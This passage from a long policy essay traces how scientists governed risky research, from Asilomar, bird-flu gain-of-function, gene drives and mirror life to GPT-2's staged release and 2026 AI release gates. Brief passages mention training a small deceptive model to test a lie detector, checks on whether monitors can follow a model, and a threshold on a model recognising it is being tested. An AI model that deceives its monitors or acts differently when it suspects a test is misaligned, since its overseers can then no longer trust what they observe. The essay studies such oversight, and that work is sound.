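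Fifty years after the first version, NIH wants to replace the guidelines. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover natural pathogens, toxins and prions as well as genetically modified organisms, while reducing the paperwork for low-risk work. It would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project. According to NIH's table of the proposed changes (2026), institutions would have to report any loss of containment that might endanger the community, and any incident, including a potential exposure, in the two highest classes of laboratory. Comments closed on 19 October.

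### Why the absence of harm proves little

No epidemic followed, but this is weak evidence that Asilomar prevented one. With good containment, a disaster is unlikely whether or not the research is dangerous. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that the research was dangerous, and that the precautions would then have prevented a disaster 95 per cent of the time. After years without a disaster, the chance that the research was dangerous would still be about 9.5 per cent.

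The later evidence is better because it doesn't depend on containment working. The mouse-virus experiments tested the feared mechanism directly. After NIH relaxed the rules, thousands of laboratories did the work with weaker barriers and still caused no epidemic. Most biologists now think the early fears about ordinary gene splicing were exaggerated. If they are right, the pause prevented little harm, but it delayed some kinds of research by only a few months, and the scientists relaxed the rules because of evidence rather than impatience.

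The episode shows that a research community can stop voluntarily, agree on graded rules and start again. It helped that the community was small, public agencies paid for most of its work, and nobody yet had a product to sell. Private investment began soon afterwards, and many of the biologists acquired shares in companies. The episode is not evidence that scientists will permanently abandon a promising line of research, because the results never required them to.

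### Who set the agenda

The scientists who wanted to do the experiments also decided which dangers to discuss at Asilomar. The organisers limited the discussion to accidental laboratory hazards and left out biological weapons, the genetic alteration of human beings, and who would own and profit from the technique. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* looks back after 25 years on "an elite group of scientists, policymakers, and journalists", and the encyclopaedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the meeting's wider significance as still controversial.

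Of the conference's omissions, its failure to discuss weapons looks worst in hindsight. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to germ warfare. Weakened bacteria and sealed cabinets protect the public from careless researchers, but not from a government that intends to cause harm.

In defence of the organisers, four days were barely enough to agree about containment, and a conference on every aspect of genetic engineering might have agreed on nothing. Berg and his colleague Maxine Singer later argued that openness about the hazards had spared researchers from restrictive laws. But a narrow technical meeting can't settle a question for people who weren't there. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to postpone the riskier experiments and appointed a board of local residents to review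 them. After months of hearings, the board approved the work with extra safeguards. Its members were not specialists, but they understood the dispute well enough to make a sensible decision, which weakens the argument that only experts can take part.

### Bird flu: discussion after the fact

In 2011, two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The natural virus rarely passed between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which changes in wild viruses should worry public health officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* traces the wide use of the term "gain of function" to these two projects.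 The term covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but the debate since then has focused on pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

Both teams had passed the usual safety reviews, but there was no public discussion beforehand of whether to make such viruses. By the time the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, examined the papers in late 2011, the viruses already existed and two journals had the manuscripts. In December the board asked the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that could help someone repeat the work. The following month, 39 influenza researchers announced a pause on similar experiments. It was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year.

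In March 2012 the board reversed its advice. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months. The revised manuscripts made the viruses look less dangerous than early press reports had suggested, and officials argued that the details would help people who monitor wild birds. The government had hoped to share the missing details only with scientists who had a good reason to see them, but it found no workable way to do so under export and freedom of information laws.

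The board's change of mind was reasonable given the new evidence, but by then it could only decide how many people should learn how to make the virus. It was too late to ask for a safer experiment or a weaker virus, as Pollack had in effect done with Berg. Fouchier had already spoken about his results at a conference, and the reviewers and editors had read the papers. If the board had examined the proposals before the work began, it could have refused them, and there would have been no details to withhold.

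### From a funding pause to a ban

After several accidents at government laboratories, the United States stopped funding certain gain-of-function studies in October 2014. At the same time, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to consider whether to fund such research and how scientists could do it safely (NSABB, 2016). The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for work that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. This review took place before the experiment, as critics had wanted, but the reviewers met in private. They approved further work by the two bird-flu laboratories in 2018, and the public learned of it only when a journalist reported it the following year.

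In 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy combined the rules into a single policy meant to replace those of 2012, 2014 and 2017. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, a day before that policy was due to take effect, and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

The new rules took more than fourteen months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the policy as prohibiting experiments like the two from 2011. Research that could only potentially lead to one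 of the seven outcomes may receive funding after a single independent body has examined the plan and its safeguards.

Several provisions resemble staged research. Scientists must check continuously whether their work has become more dangerous than expected. If it may meet the definition of dangerous gain of function, they must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to halt its agents in May 2026. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that the rules didn't apply. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

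The wording may be harder to apply than the stopping rule. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy replaces a limited list of regulated pathogens with a judgement about consequences. This closes a loophole, since a list can't include an organism nobody has thought of. But two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a risk is "substantial" or merely potential, and the answer decides whether the work is banned or eligible for review. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules more confusing.

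Other specialists object to the ban itself. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* describes such studies as intended to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines and treatments. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) worry that the restrictions will leave the country less ready for an outbreak. The strength of this objection depends on how often dangerous experiments, rather than safer ones, have produced knowledge that people used. The bird-flu studies gave people monitoring the virus some changes to look for, but supporters have struggled to name an outbreak that this knowledge prevented.

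In late 2026 the system was still incomplete. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 to publish guidance, and projects flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until both are in place. The deadlines fell in October and November, but the agencies don't appear to have announced the review body or the guidance. The ban also doesn't cover institutions that take no federal money, so a privately funded company can still legally do research that is banned at a federally funded university, although the government encourages such companies to adopt similar oversight.

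### Gene drives: rules before the first release

Researchers who worked on gene drives started the discussion much earlier. A gene normally passes to about half of an animal's offspring, but a gene drive passes to nearly all of them, so it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't help the animals. People might use one to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ornes credits the biologist Kevin Esvelt with pioneering the use of CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to make such drives in 2013.

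Esvelt and his colleagues published the idea in July 2014, before anyone had demonstrated a drive of this kind. In one paper they described what it might do and how a second drive might overwrite the first. In another, written with specialists in policy and ecology, they called for public discussion and better regulation before any release. In early 2015 Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier, two biologists in California, reported a working version in fruit flies. They had reached a similar idea independently, so withholding the 2014 papers wouldn't have prevented their experiment. Later that year both groups joined other researchers in recommending laboratory safeguards, including more than one kind of barrier.

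The reason for such care is easy to calculate. Suppose animals mate at random, the drive always copies itself, and carrying it does no harm. If a fraction *q* of the gene copies in a population carry the drive, the fraction after *n* generations is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(2ⁿ)

Starting from 1 per cent, the drive reaches about 28 per cent after five generations and more than 99 per cent after nine. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at around 1 per cent. A real drive would spread less perfectly, but even a few escaped insects might start the spread.

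In 2016 the US National Academies recommended a phased testing pathway, which moves from preparation to laboratory work, field research, staged releases into the environment and monitoring afterwards. At each point researchers would decide whether the evidence justified going on. This is almost the same as staged research in AI, but the step from the laboratory to the field is a weak point, because a small outdoor trial doesn't stay small if the organism is designed to spread. Esvelt later favoured gene drives that lose their power after a limited number of generations, which would make a small first release possible again. By discussing the danger early, researchers could change the design of the drives as well as the barriers around them.

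### Mirror life: deciding not to begin

Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some scientists think it would take more than ten years and a lot of money.

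In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium and that the predators of ordinary bacteria might be unable to eat it. If it escaped the laboratory, it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of the scientists had considered mirror organisms a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, the geneticist George Church said in 2010 that mirror pathogens couldn't infect people, but he later signed the warning. This is good evidence that discussion corrects errors, since people who understood the subject abandoned a view that had suited their own research.

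In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, members of the group argue that work to develop mirror life should stop, rather than proceed slowly, unless compelling evidence shows that the bacteria don't pose unacceptable risks. They would let scientists keep making mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, for medicine. Most of the expected benefits come from these molecules, so little would be lost by the prohibition. A ban on advanced AI would give up much more, which is one reason we can't tell from this example whether AI needs a moratorium.

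In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington disputes the danger, saying that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and wouldn't survive well. He may be right, since they would find fewer usable nutrients. But John Glass, one of the scientists behind the warning, says in the same article that nobody in the group has thought of a countermeasure strong enough to save the biosphere. It would be reckless to settle the dispute by building a mirror bacterium.

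RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* explains that staged research is a poor fit for mirror life because there are few reliable early signs of danger, and by the first successful experiment it might already be too late for containment. Researchers have no equivalent of the neutron count that Fermi plotted as his reactor approached criticality. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* adds that approval gates are not enough even if every legitimate scientist respects them, because each approved step makes the next one easier for someone who doesn't ask permission. It argues that researchers should stop early enough that no such person could complete the remaining steps. This is among the best arguments against staged research in general, and Metzinger had the same worry about research on conscious AI.

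So far the warning seems to have had an effect. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that members of the group don't believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria, and a team writing for Think Global Health knows of no scientist who still plans to. Meetings on the subject have taken place in Paris and Manchester, and the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) contains the proceedings of a workshop. In March 2026 a scientific advisory board to the UN Secretary-General called for a global forum to agree on red lines, according to ECOticias. The American policy of July 2026 counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain of function, so the US government won't fund it. These results are encouraging, but scientists have given up something none of them could yet do, and the agreement will be harder to keep when a laboratory is a year away from success. In Noema's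 *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a drug company promising that its mirror life is perfectly safe because it will never leave containment.

### How much to tell the reviewers

People who read a public warning about mirror life also learn that it might make a devastating weapon. The warning therefore creates an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards* and distinguished several kinds. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many known ideas is the dangerous one.

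Reviewers face a dilemma because they often need the details to judge a risk, and the details can create it. If they know only that a team plans to "modify a virus", they can't tell whether the plan is harmless. If they receive a complete protocol, each of them becomes a possible source of a leak. Suppose each reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a fatal flaw and a 1 per cent chance of letting the details out, independently of the others:

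| People who see the details | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 5 | 67% | 5% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% |
| 20 | 99% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. The first few reviewers find most of the problems, while the risk of a leak keeps growing with each reviewer added. Reviewers also share training and assumptions, so the twentieth virologist adds less than the table shows. An ecologist or a security specialist might add more.

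Full publication gives the most people a chance to find mistakes and lets outsiders check whether the reviewers did their job. It suits research whose details help defenders much more than attackers. Its great disadvantage is that nobody can take it back. According to Noema, Church told *Harvard Magazine* that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from the published work on mirror biology.

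Redaction, which leaves out the dangerous parts of a paper, protects against data hazards but does little to contain ideas. After 2011, virologists knew that H5N1 could gain the ability to spread between mammals, and removing details from the papers could not change that. A capable team can often work out the missing details, while a public health laboratory with less time can't. Redaction also fails if anyone else who has the information publishes it, a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

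Butlin and Lappas recommend giving vetted experts access to the most sensitive findings on AI consciousness, which keeps the details available to people who need them. But if an institution that dislikes criticism chooses the experts, it may choose badly. The private reviews of bird-flu research after 2017 show how easily vetted access becomes secrecy. RAND considers secrecy unworkable for mirror life because the materials and skills are available around the world. It also argues that openness builds the trust rival countries need to all hold back.

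The 2026 policy combines elements of each approach. The U.S. Government requires reviewers to include information hazards among the harms they consider. It expects institutions to protect sensitive information, for instance with non-disclosure agreements, and to consider telling journals about risky work before submitting a manuscript. The independent review body must name its members and report on its recommendations every year, leaving out details that would endanger security. Outsiders can see who made the decisions and how often they refused, even if they can't read the protocols.

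The dilemma is easiest to manage before the work begins. Pollack needed to know only which virus and which bacterium Berg planned to use, and neither fact would have helped anyone cause cancer. The bird-flu board reviewed the work after it was done, so it had to read two finished recipes. AI developers are in a similar position, because a plan to train a model to deceive is much less useful to a thief than the trained model. Reviewers who see the plan can ask for a smaller model, a different trait or no experiment at all, in which case there would be no results to redact.

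## Staged publication of AI models since GPT-2

AI developers have mostly consulted outsiders after building a model, when the main remaining question is who may have it. The first large trial of this approach began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any text. Given the opening of a news story, it invented the rest. OpenAI had already trained four versions, but it published only the smallest because it feared people would use the larger ones to automate fake news, spam and fake accounts. OpenAI staged only the release, not the research, since later findings could not affect whether it built the largest model.

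### Four models in nine months

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report by Irene Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as model size increased. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI also hoped to give society time to adapt.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
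|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | a paper describing all four models |
| May | 355 million | a collection of the models' output and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | a better detector |

Four universities studied the 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased full-sized one. Cornell tested whether people believed the text the models generated. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the models, the University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the generated text after someone trained the model further.

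The Cornell researchers found that 72 per cent of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects human selection as well as the program's output. In a later survey, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest.

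OpenAI said the small difference between the last two credibility scores made it more inclined to release the largest model. This reasoning is reasonable if the previous model has done no harm, but using it repeatedly would be dangerous, because a company that only checks whether each model is much more dangerous than the last can reach any level of danger in small steps. OpenAI had no fixed limit for credibility like the critical point with which Fermi's team compared every reading.

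In August, OpenAI estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent accurate, but the one it published in November caught only about 95 per cent of the largest model's output. If 100 of a website's 10,000 articles are machine-written, a detector that labels 95 per cent of both kinds correctly will catch 95 of them but also wrongly flag 495 human-written articles. At 99.9 per cent, it would catch nearly all the machine-written articles and wrongly flag about ten human-written ones.

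The Middlebury researchers trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and showed that the copies could produce propaganda for each cause. OpenAI watched for real attempts to misuse the model. It found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The company acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. It also expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable, so nine months without known misuse of GPT-2 were weak evidence that its successors wouldn't be misused.

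### Was the danger exaggerated?

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic specialists in language processing had reacted mostly with hostility. The critics said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI's only reason to withhold it was to attract publicity. Outsiders couldn't settle the argument by testing the full model, because only OpenAI had it.

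OpenAI had answered some objections in advance. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that collects documents from the dispute, quotes the company as calling its decision to withhold the model an experiment and saying it wasn't sure this was right. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and leave time to discuss what the field should do about more dangerous systems.

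The partnerships better answered the complaint about checking, since four outside teams could examine the full model. But OpenAI had chosen the teams, and a partner that publishes unflattering results may worry about losing its access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. This would remove that worry and probably bring in people a company wouldn't think to ask.

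The publicity may also have increased the risk. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) points out that the chance of serious misuse depends partly on whether malicious people have noticed a capability, how skilled they are, and whether using it is worth the effort. A company that announces that its model is too dangerous to publish attracts their attention. OpenAI would have found it hard to start a public debate about publication without attracting it.

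In hindsight, GPT-2 did little harm. In 2024 Jack Clark, who helped make the decision to stage its release at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, compared the experience to a saying among financial traders that somebody can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Zvi Mowshowitz defends the decision in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Critics had demanded the full model immediately, when nobody knew what effect it would have, and he argues that the concerns look silly only because everyone now knows the outcome.

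Mowshowitz adds that releasing a model in steps lets the developer test it while they can still turn it off. This was only partly true of GPT-2, because OpenAI couldn't recall the weights it had already published, though it could have cancelled the next release.

### Two replications

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full-sized GPT-2. He explains in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. The project took about 200 hours and cost him only €600 to €800, because Google had lent him the expensive computers for free. He said he would publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

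Leahy published his long argument for releasing the model on 6 June and changed his mind a week later. OpenAI had contacted him almost at once, and three of its researchers talked with him for an hour by phone or online. They told him things he hadn't known about the possible dangers, but he still wasn't convinced. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him by arguing that someone would eventually build a system that really was dangerous, and that researchers would need to be used to waiting when a colleague raised a safety concern. Leahy still believed most of what he had written about GPT-2, but he withheld the model because of the precedent his decision would set.

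The discussions also corrected a factual error. With OpenAI's help, Leahy found that his model was much weaker than the original. On two standard tests of text prediction, where lower scores are better, the original scored 18.67 to his model's 43.79 and 8.63 to its 109.47. He writes in *Addendum* that he had let his training and test data mix, and that he doubted his model was even as dangerous as the smallest one OpenAI had released. Some commentators therefore dismissed his restraint as symbolic. He had little to lose by withholding a poor model, so his case doesn't show what a researcher with a valuable one would do.

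Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, worked with colleagues to publish a full-sized replication of GPT-2 after OpenAI had released its third GPT-2 model but before it released the fourth. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing. Neither student had worked on language models before. They reasoned that if they could do it, so could many others, and so delaying release did little to stop anyone with bad intentions. They also thought that defenders needed large models to detect text from other large models.

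They had tried several times to ask GPT-2's creators about technical details, without success. Nobody knows whether a conversation like Leahy's would have changed their decision to release their model, and they may well have been right about the risk. They adapted their code from Grover, a similar text generator whose more cautious developers had held back its largest versions. As Grover shows, a team can withhold its finished model and still publish most of what someone else needs to build one.

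### The unilateralist's curse

In August 2019 OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had published the full-sized model. The company took this as a sign that coordination was difficult but possible. Students at Brown University then published their full-sized replication, after which the other groups' caution no longer made much difference.

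Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, had described this pattern. If several groups can each do something that affects everybody, and each acts on its own judgement, the group that most underestimates the harm will act, even when all of them want only the common good. Harmful actions therefore happen more often than they should.

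For example, suppose that publishing a certain model would be harmful. Ten groups can publish it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be safe. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

If ten groups can each publish a harmful model, and each independently judges its safety correctly nine times out of ten, the chance that at least one publishes it is 65 per cent. With five groups the chance is 41 per cent, and with twenty it is 88 per cent. If the ten groups agreed to publish only when at least six of them thought the model safe, the chance of a harmful release would fall to about one in 7,000.

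Real groups share information and assumptions, so their mistakes aren't independent. This makes a lone mistaken release less likely than the calculation suggests, but a mistaken majority more likely. Voting protects against one group's bad judgement, but not against an error that all the groups make.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone when others in the same position have decided not to act. Leahy more or less followed it, since he deferred to a norm while disagreeing about the case. An obvious drawback of the principle is that people would defer to the majority even when it is wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support the principle. People who ignored a consensus have often done a great deal of good.

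The argument for conformity is strongest when an action can't be undone. Any group that wrongly withholds a useful model can publish it later, but no group can take back the weights of a dangerous one. The unilateralist's curse doesn't require bad motives, so good intentions won't prevent it. Researchers have to find out who else could publish and what those people think. OpenAI said this was hard in 2019, because companies didn't like to talk about unreleased work and it often wasn't clear whom to ask.

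### New rules for publishing research

OpenAI continued these discussions through the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups. In 2021 the Partnership made six recommendations on publishing risky research. It asked researchers to state the possible consequences of their work, and conferences to set up a separate review for risky papers. It also asked research leaders to praise staff who found problems and to consider consequences early in a project, which was the recommendation closest to staged research.

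NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had already tried a simpler measure. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of these statements and found that they varied greatly in how specific they were and how much they discussed harms as well as benefits. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who collected the statements from the whole conference, concluded that researchers needed better incentives and clearer guidance. After a year, NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist.

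Writing the statements made thousands of researchers think briefly about a question that many had never had to answer. But they usually wrote them after finishing the work, when it was too late to change the experiments.

Some researchers doubted that AI should borrow its publication rules from other fields. Computer security specialists usually favour disclosing a flaw once the software's maker has had time to fix it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) concludes that openness probably does less for security in AI than in computer security. GPT-2, for example, could be used to write misleading text, and people's tendency to believe what they read can't be fixed within days the way a faulty program can.

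Withholding a model can also benefit its developer. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) warned that a company could suppress embarrassing findings and call it responsible release, and that this might lead others to recreate the systems without proper controls. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) adds that norms against releasing models may concentrate knowledge in a few companies. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a model for safety or for profit. A developer can make its motives easier to judge by saying in advance which findings would lead it to release the model.

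### From publishing models to renting them out

When OpenAI finished GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and let customers send text to a copy on its own servers. This arrangement lets a developer watch for misuse, block certain requests and withdraw the model.

A developer controls a hosted model only while its weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later. Solaiman, who recounts the leak in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), says that substantial research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. A leak after 12 days therefore ends a staged release before anyone can learn much from it.

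OpenAI came to call its approach iterative deployment. It now says it was too cautious with GPT-2 and other models of that time because it was preparing for a single moment when AI would suddenly become powerful. Today it expects gradual progress and wants to learn from each release.

Mowshowitz thinks this account leaves out the main effect of releasing ChatGPT in 2022, a rush of spending and competition. A developer that releases a model to learn about safety may leave itself, and everyone else, with less time to use what it learns. Other companies also get used to publishing as soon as a model is ready. He would accept a faster pace when the developer keeps the weights, because the developer then has better options if something goes wrong.

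OpenAI still publishes some model weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained them further, as an attacker might, to see how dangerous they could become. This is the right test for weights that anyone can modify, because a model's refusals are very weak evidence of what it will do once someone has trained them away.

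### Rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. This allowed each company to look for problems that the other's tests were poorly designed to find.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most of its tests. Two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were considerably more willing to help with simulated requests for dangerous things such as drugs and weapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. Those models therefore made few false statements but were often unhelpful, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

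A competitor has the skill to find faults and a motive to report them, but it also has reasons to be tactful, since the other company is testing its models at the same time. The main weakness for staging was that the public could already use the models, so the findings could help with the next release but couldn't delay this one. By contrast, the four universities had received the largest GPT-2 before everyone else did.

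### Restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a selected group of organisations. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic wanted the companies and volunteers who maintain widely used programs to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days. Astra was the first model OpenAI classed as having Critical abilities in cybersecurity. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities. Most of the protection comes from these refusals and the choice of testers, because a first stage of a few days is much too short to reveal slow or well-hidden misuse.

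These releases were delayed for a different reason than GPT-2's. OpenAI spent most of 2019 finding out whether its model was dangerous. By 2026 both companies already believed their models were dangerous, and Anthropic in particular was trying to give defenders a head start. Such a release can succeed even if nobody learns anything new about the model, as long as the defenders work fast enough.

### How much time does staging buy?

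A head start ends when attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. Both estimates are averages over general ability, and the lag may be shorter for writing essays than for breaking into computers. Some attackers don't have to wait for an open model, because they can steal a closed one or buy access through an intermediary.

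Commey offers a way to calculate what a head start is worth. Suppose that attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, so that they wait 1/λ years on average. Chosen defenders put their protection in place at a rate of μ, and the public gets the model after τ years. The chance that the defenders finish before either of the other two events is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the defenders' chance of beating the attackers, and the second is the chance that one side has finished before the public release. For a head start of one year, the formula gives these results:

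| Average time defenders need | Attackers wait three months on average | Attackers wait a year on average |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 11% | 26% |
| Six months | 33% | 63% |
| One month | 75% | 92% |

If defenders need two years and attackers three months, even an unlimited head start would succeed only one time in nine. Faster repairs would help far more than a longer wait. A large software company may fix a flaw in a month, but a hospital that updates its equipment every other year will still be exposed, no matter who had the model first. The companies releasing models therefore need to help with repairs as well as choose who gets early access.

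Commey also shows that withholding a model can delay defenders more than attackers. A foreign intelligence agency probably has other ways to get a comparable model, while a volunteer who maintains free software may have none. In an illustrative case, attackers wait a little over a year on average for a substitute, and defenders wait nearly a year and a half. After one year of restriction, 61 per cent of the attackers would have a substitute, but only 50 per cent of the defenders would. Unskilled criminals, however, have few alternatives, and a public release would give almost all of them access they would otherwise lack. Safeguards that an expert can remove may therefore still be worth having, because they stop some non-experts.

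The best release policy remains unclear. Commey compared four policies, from permanent restriction to nearly unrestricted weights, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each performed best under some of them. Permanent restriction performed best in 8 per cent of cases when he kept the assumptions within narrow ranges and in 32 per cent when he widened them. He chose the input figures for illustration. He also assumed that a substitute was equally likely to appear on any day, whereas a rival's new model usually becomes available all at once to everyone who can run it.

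The cost of reproducing a model also keeps falling after its release. The Brown students valued the computing for their GPT-2 at $50,000 in 2019, and by 2024 Willison put the cost of training a similar model at about $20. A developer that holds a model back for six months has to use that time on protections that will still work when almost anyone can build a similar model.

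## Who decides on the next step, and whether they will stop

A developer can hold a model back only if it has people who are able and willing to refuse to continue. The fifth premise of the argument for staged research is that these people will stop when the evidence calls for it. Whether they do depends partly on the company's decision process and partly on what its competitors are doing.

### What a gate needs

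A working gate has five parts: a criterion that people set in advance, evidence, a reviewer, the power to refuse, and a consequence.

Suppose the team with the tiny deceptive model agrees, before training it, on a criterion for building a larger one: the detector must catch at least 80 of 100 lies in each language. The three named reviewers use the test results as their evidence. They can block the larger run if the computers are set to reject the job until all three have signed. If any of them refuses, the run stays off until the team has fixed the problem, and anyone who starts it anyway loses access to the machines.

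The detector caught 94 lies in English and 11 in French, so the team failed to meet its own written criterion. Without that criterion, someone would probably have suggested going ahead in English.

The rules also have to cover cases where the evidence is unclear, which are common in AI. If work continues unless somebody proves it dangerous, a poor test benefits the people who want to continue. Stopping work unless somebody shows that it is safe enough gives them a reason to pay for a better test, because a poor one would delay them.

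### OpenAI's stage reviews

OpenAI's system of 18 November 2026 puts one safety review before internal deployment and another before external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) lists what the company does before each move:

| Move | Checks and safeguards beforehand |
|---|---|
| Research to internal deployment | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can follow the model; replays of past coding work; filters against misuse, set up as they are for the public |
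| Internal to external deployment | More alignment and safety tests; automated attacks on the safeguards; a fresh look at alerts from internal use; outside testing for the most capable models |

The criterion for taking the next step is the vaguest part. OpenAI asks whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, which is the right question but leaves a lot to judgment. Its September guidelines for training runs were more specific on one point, calling for a blocking threshold on how often a model recognises that it is being tested.

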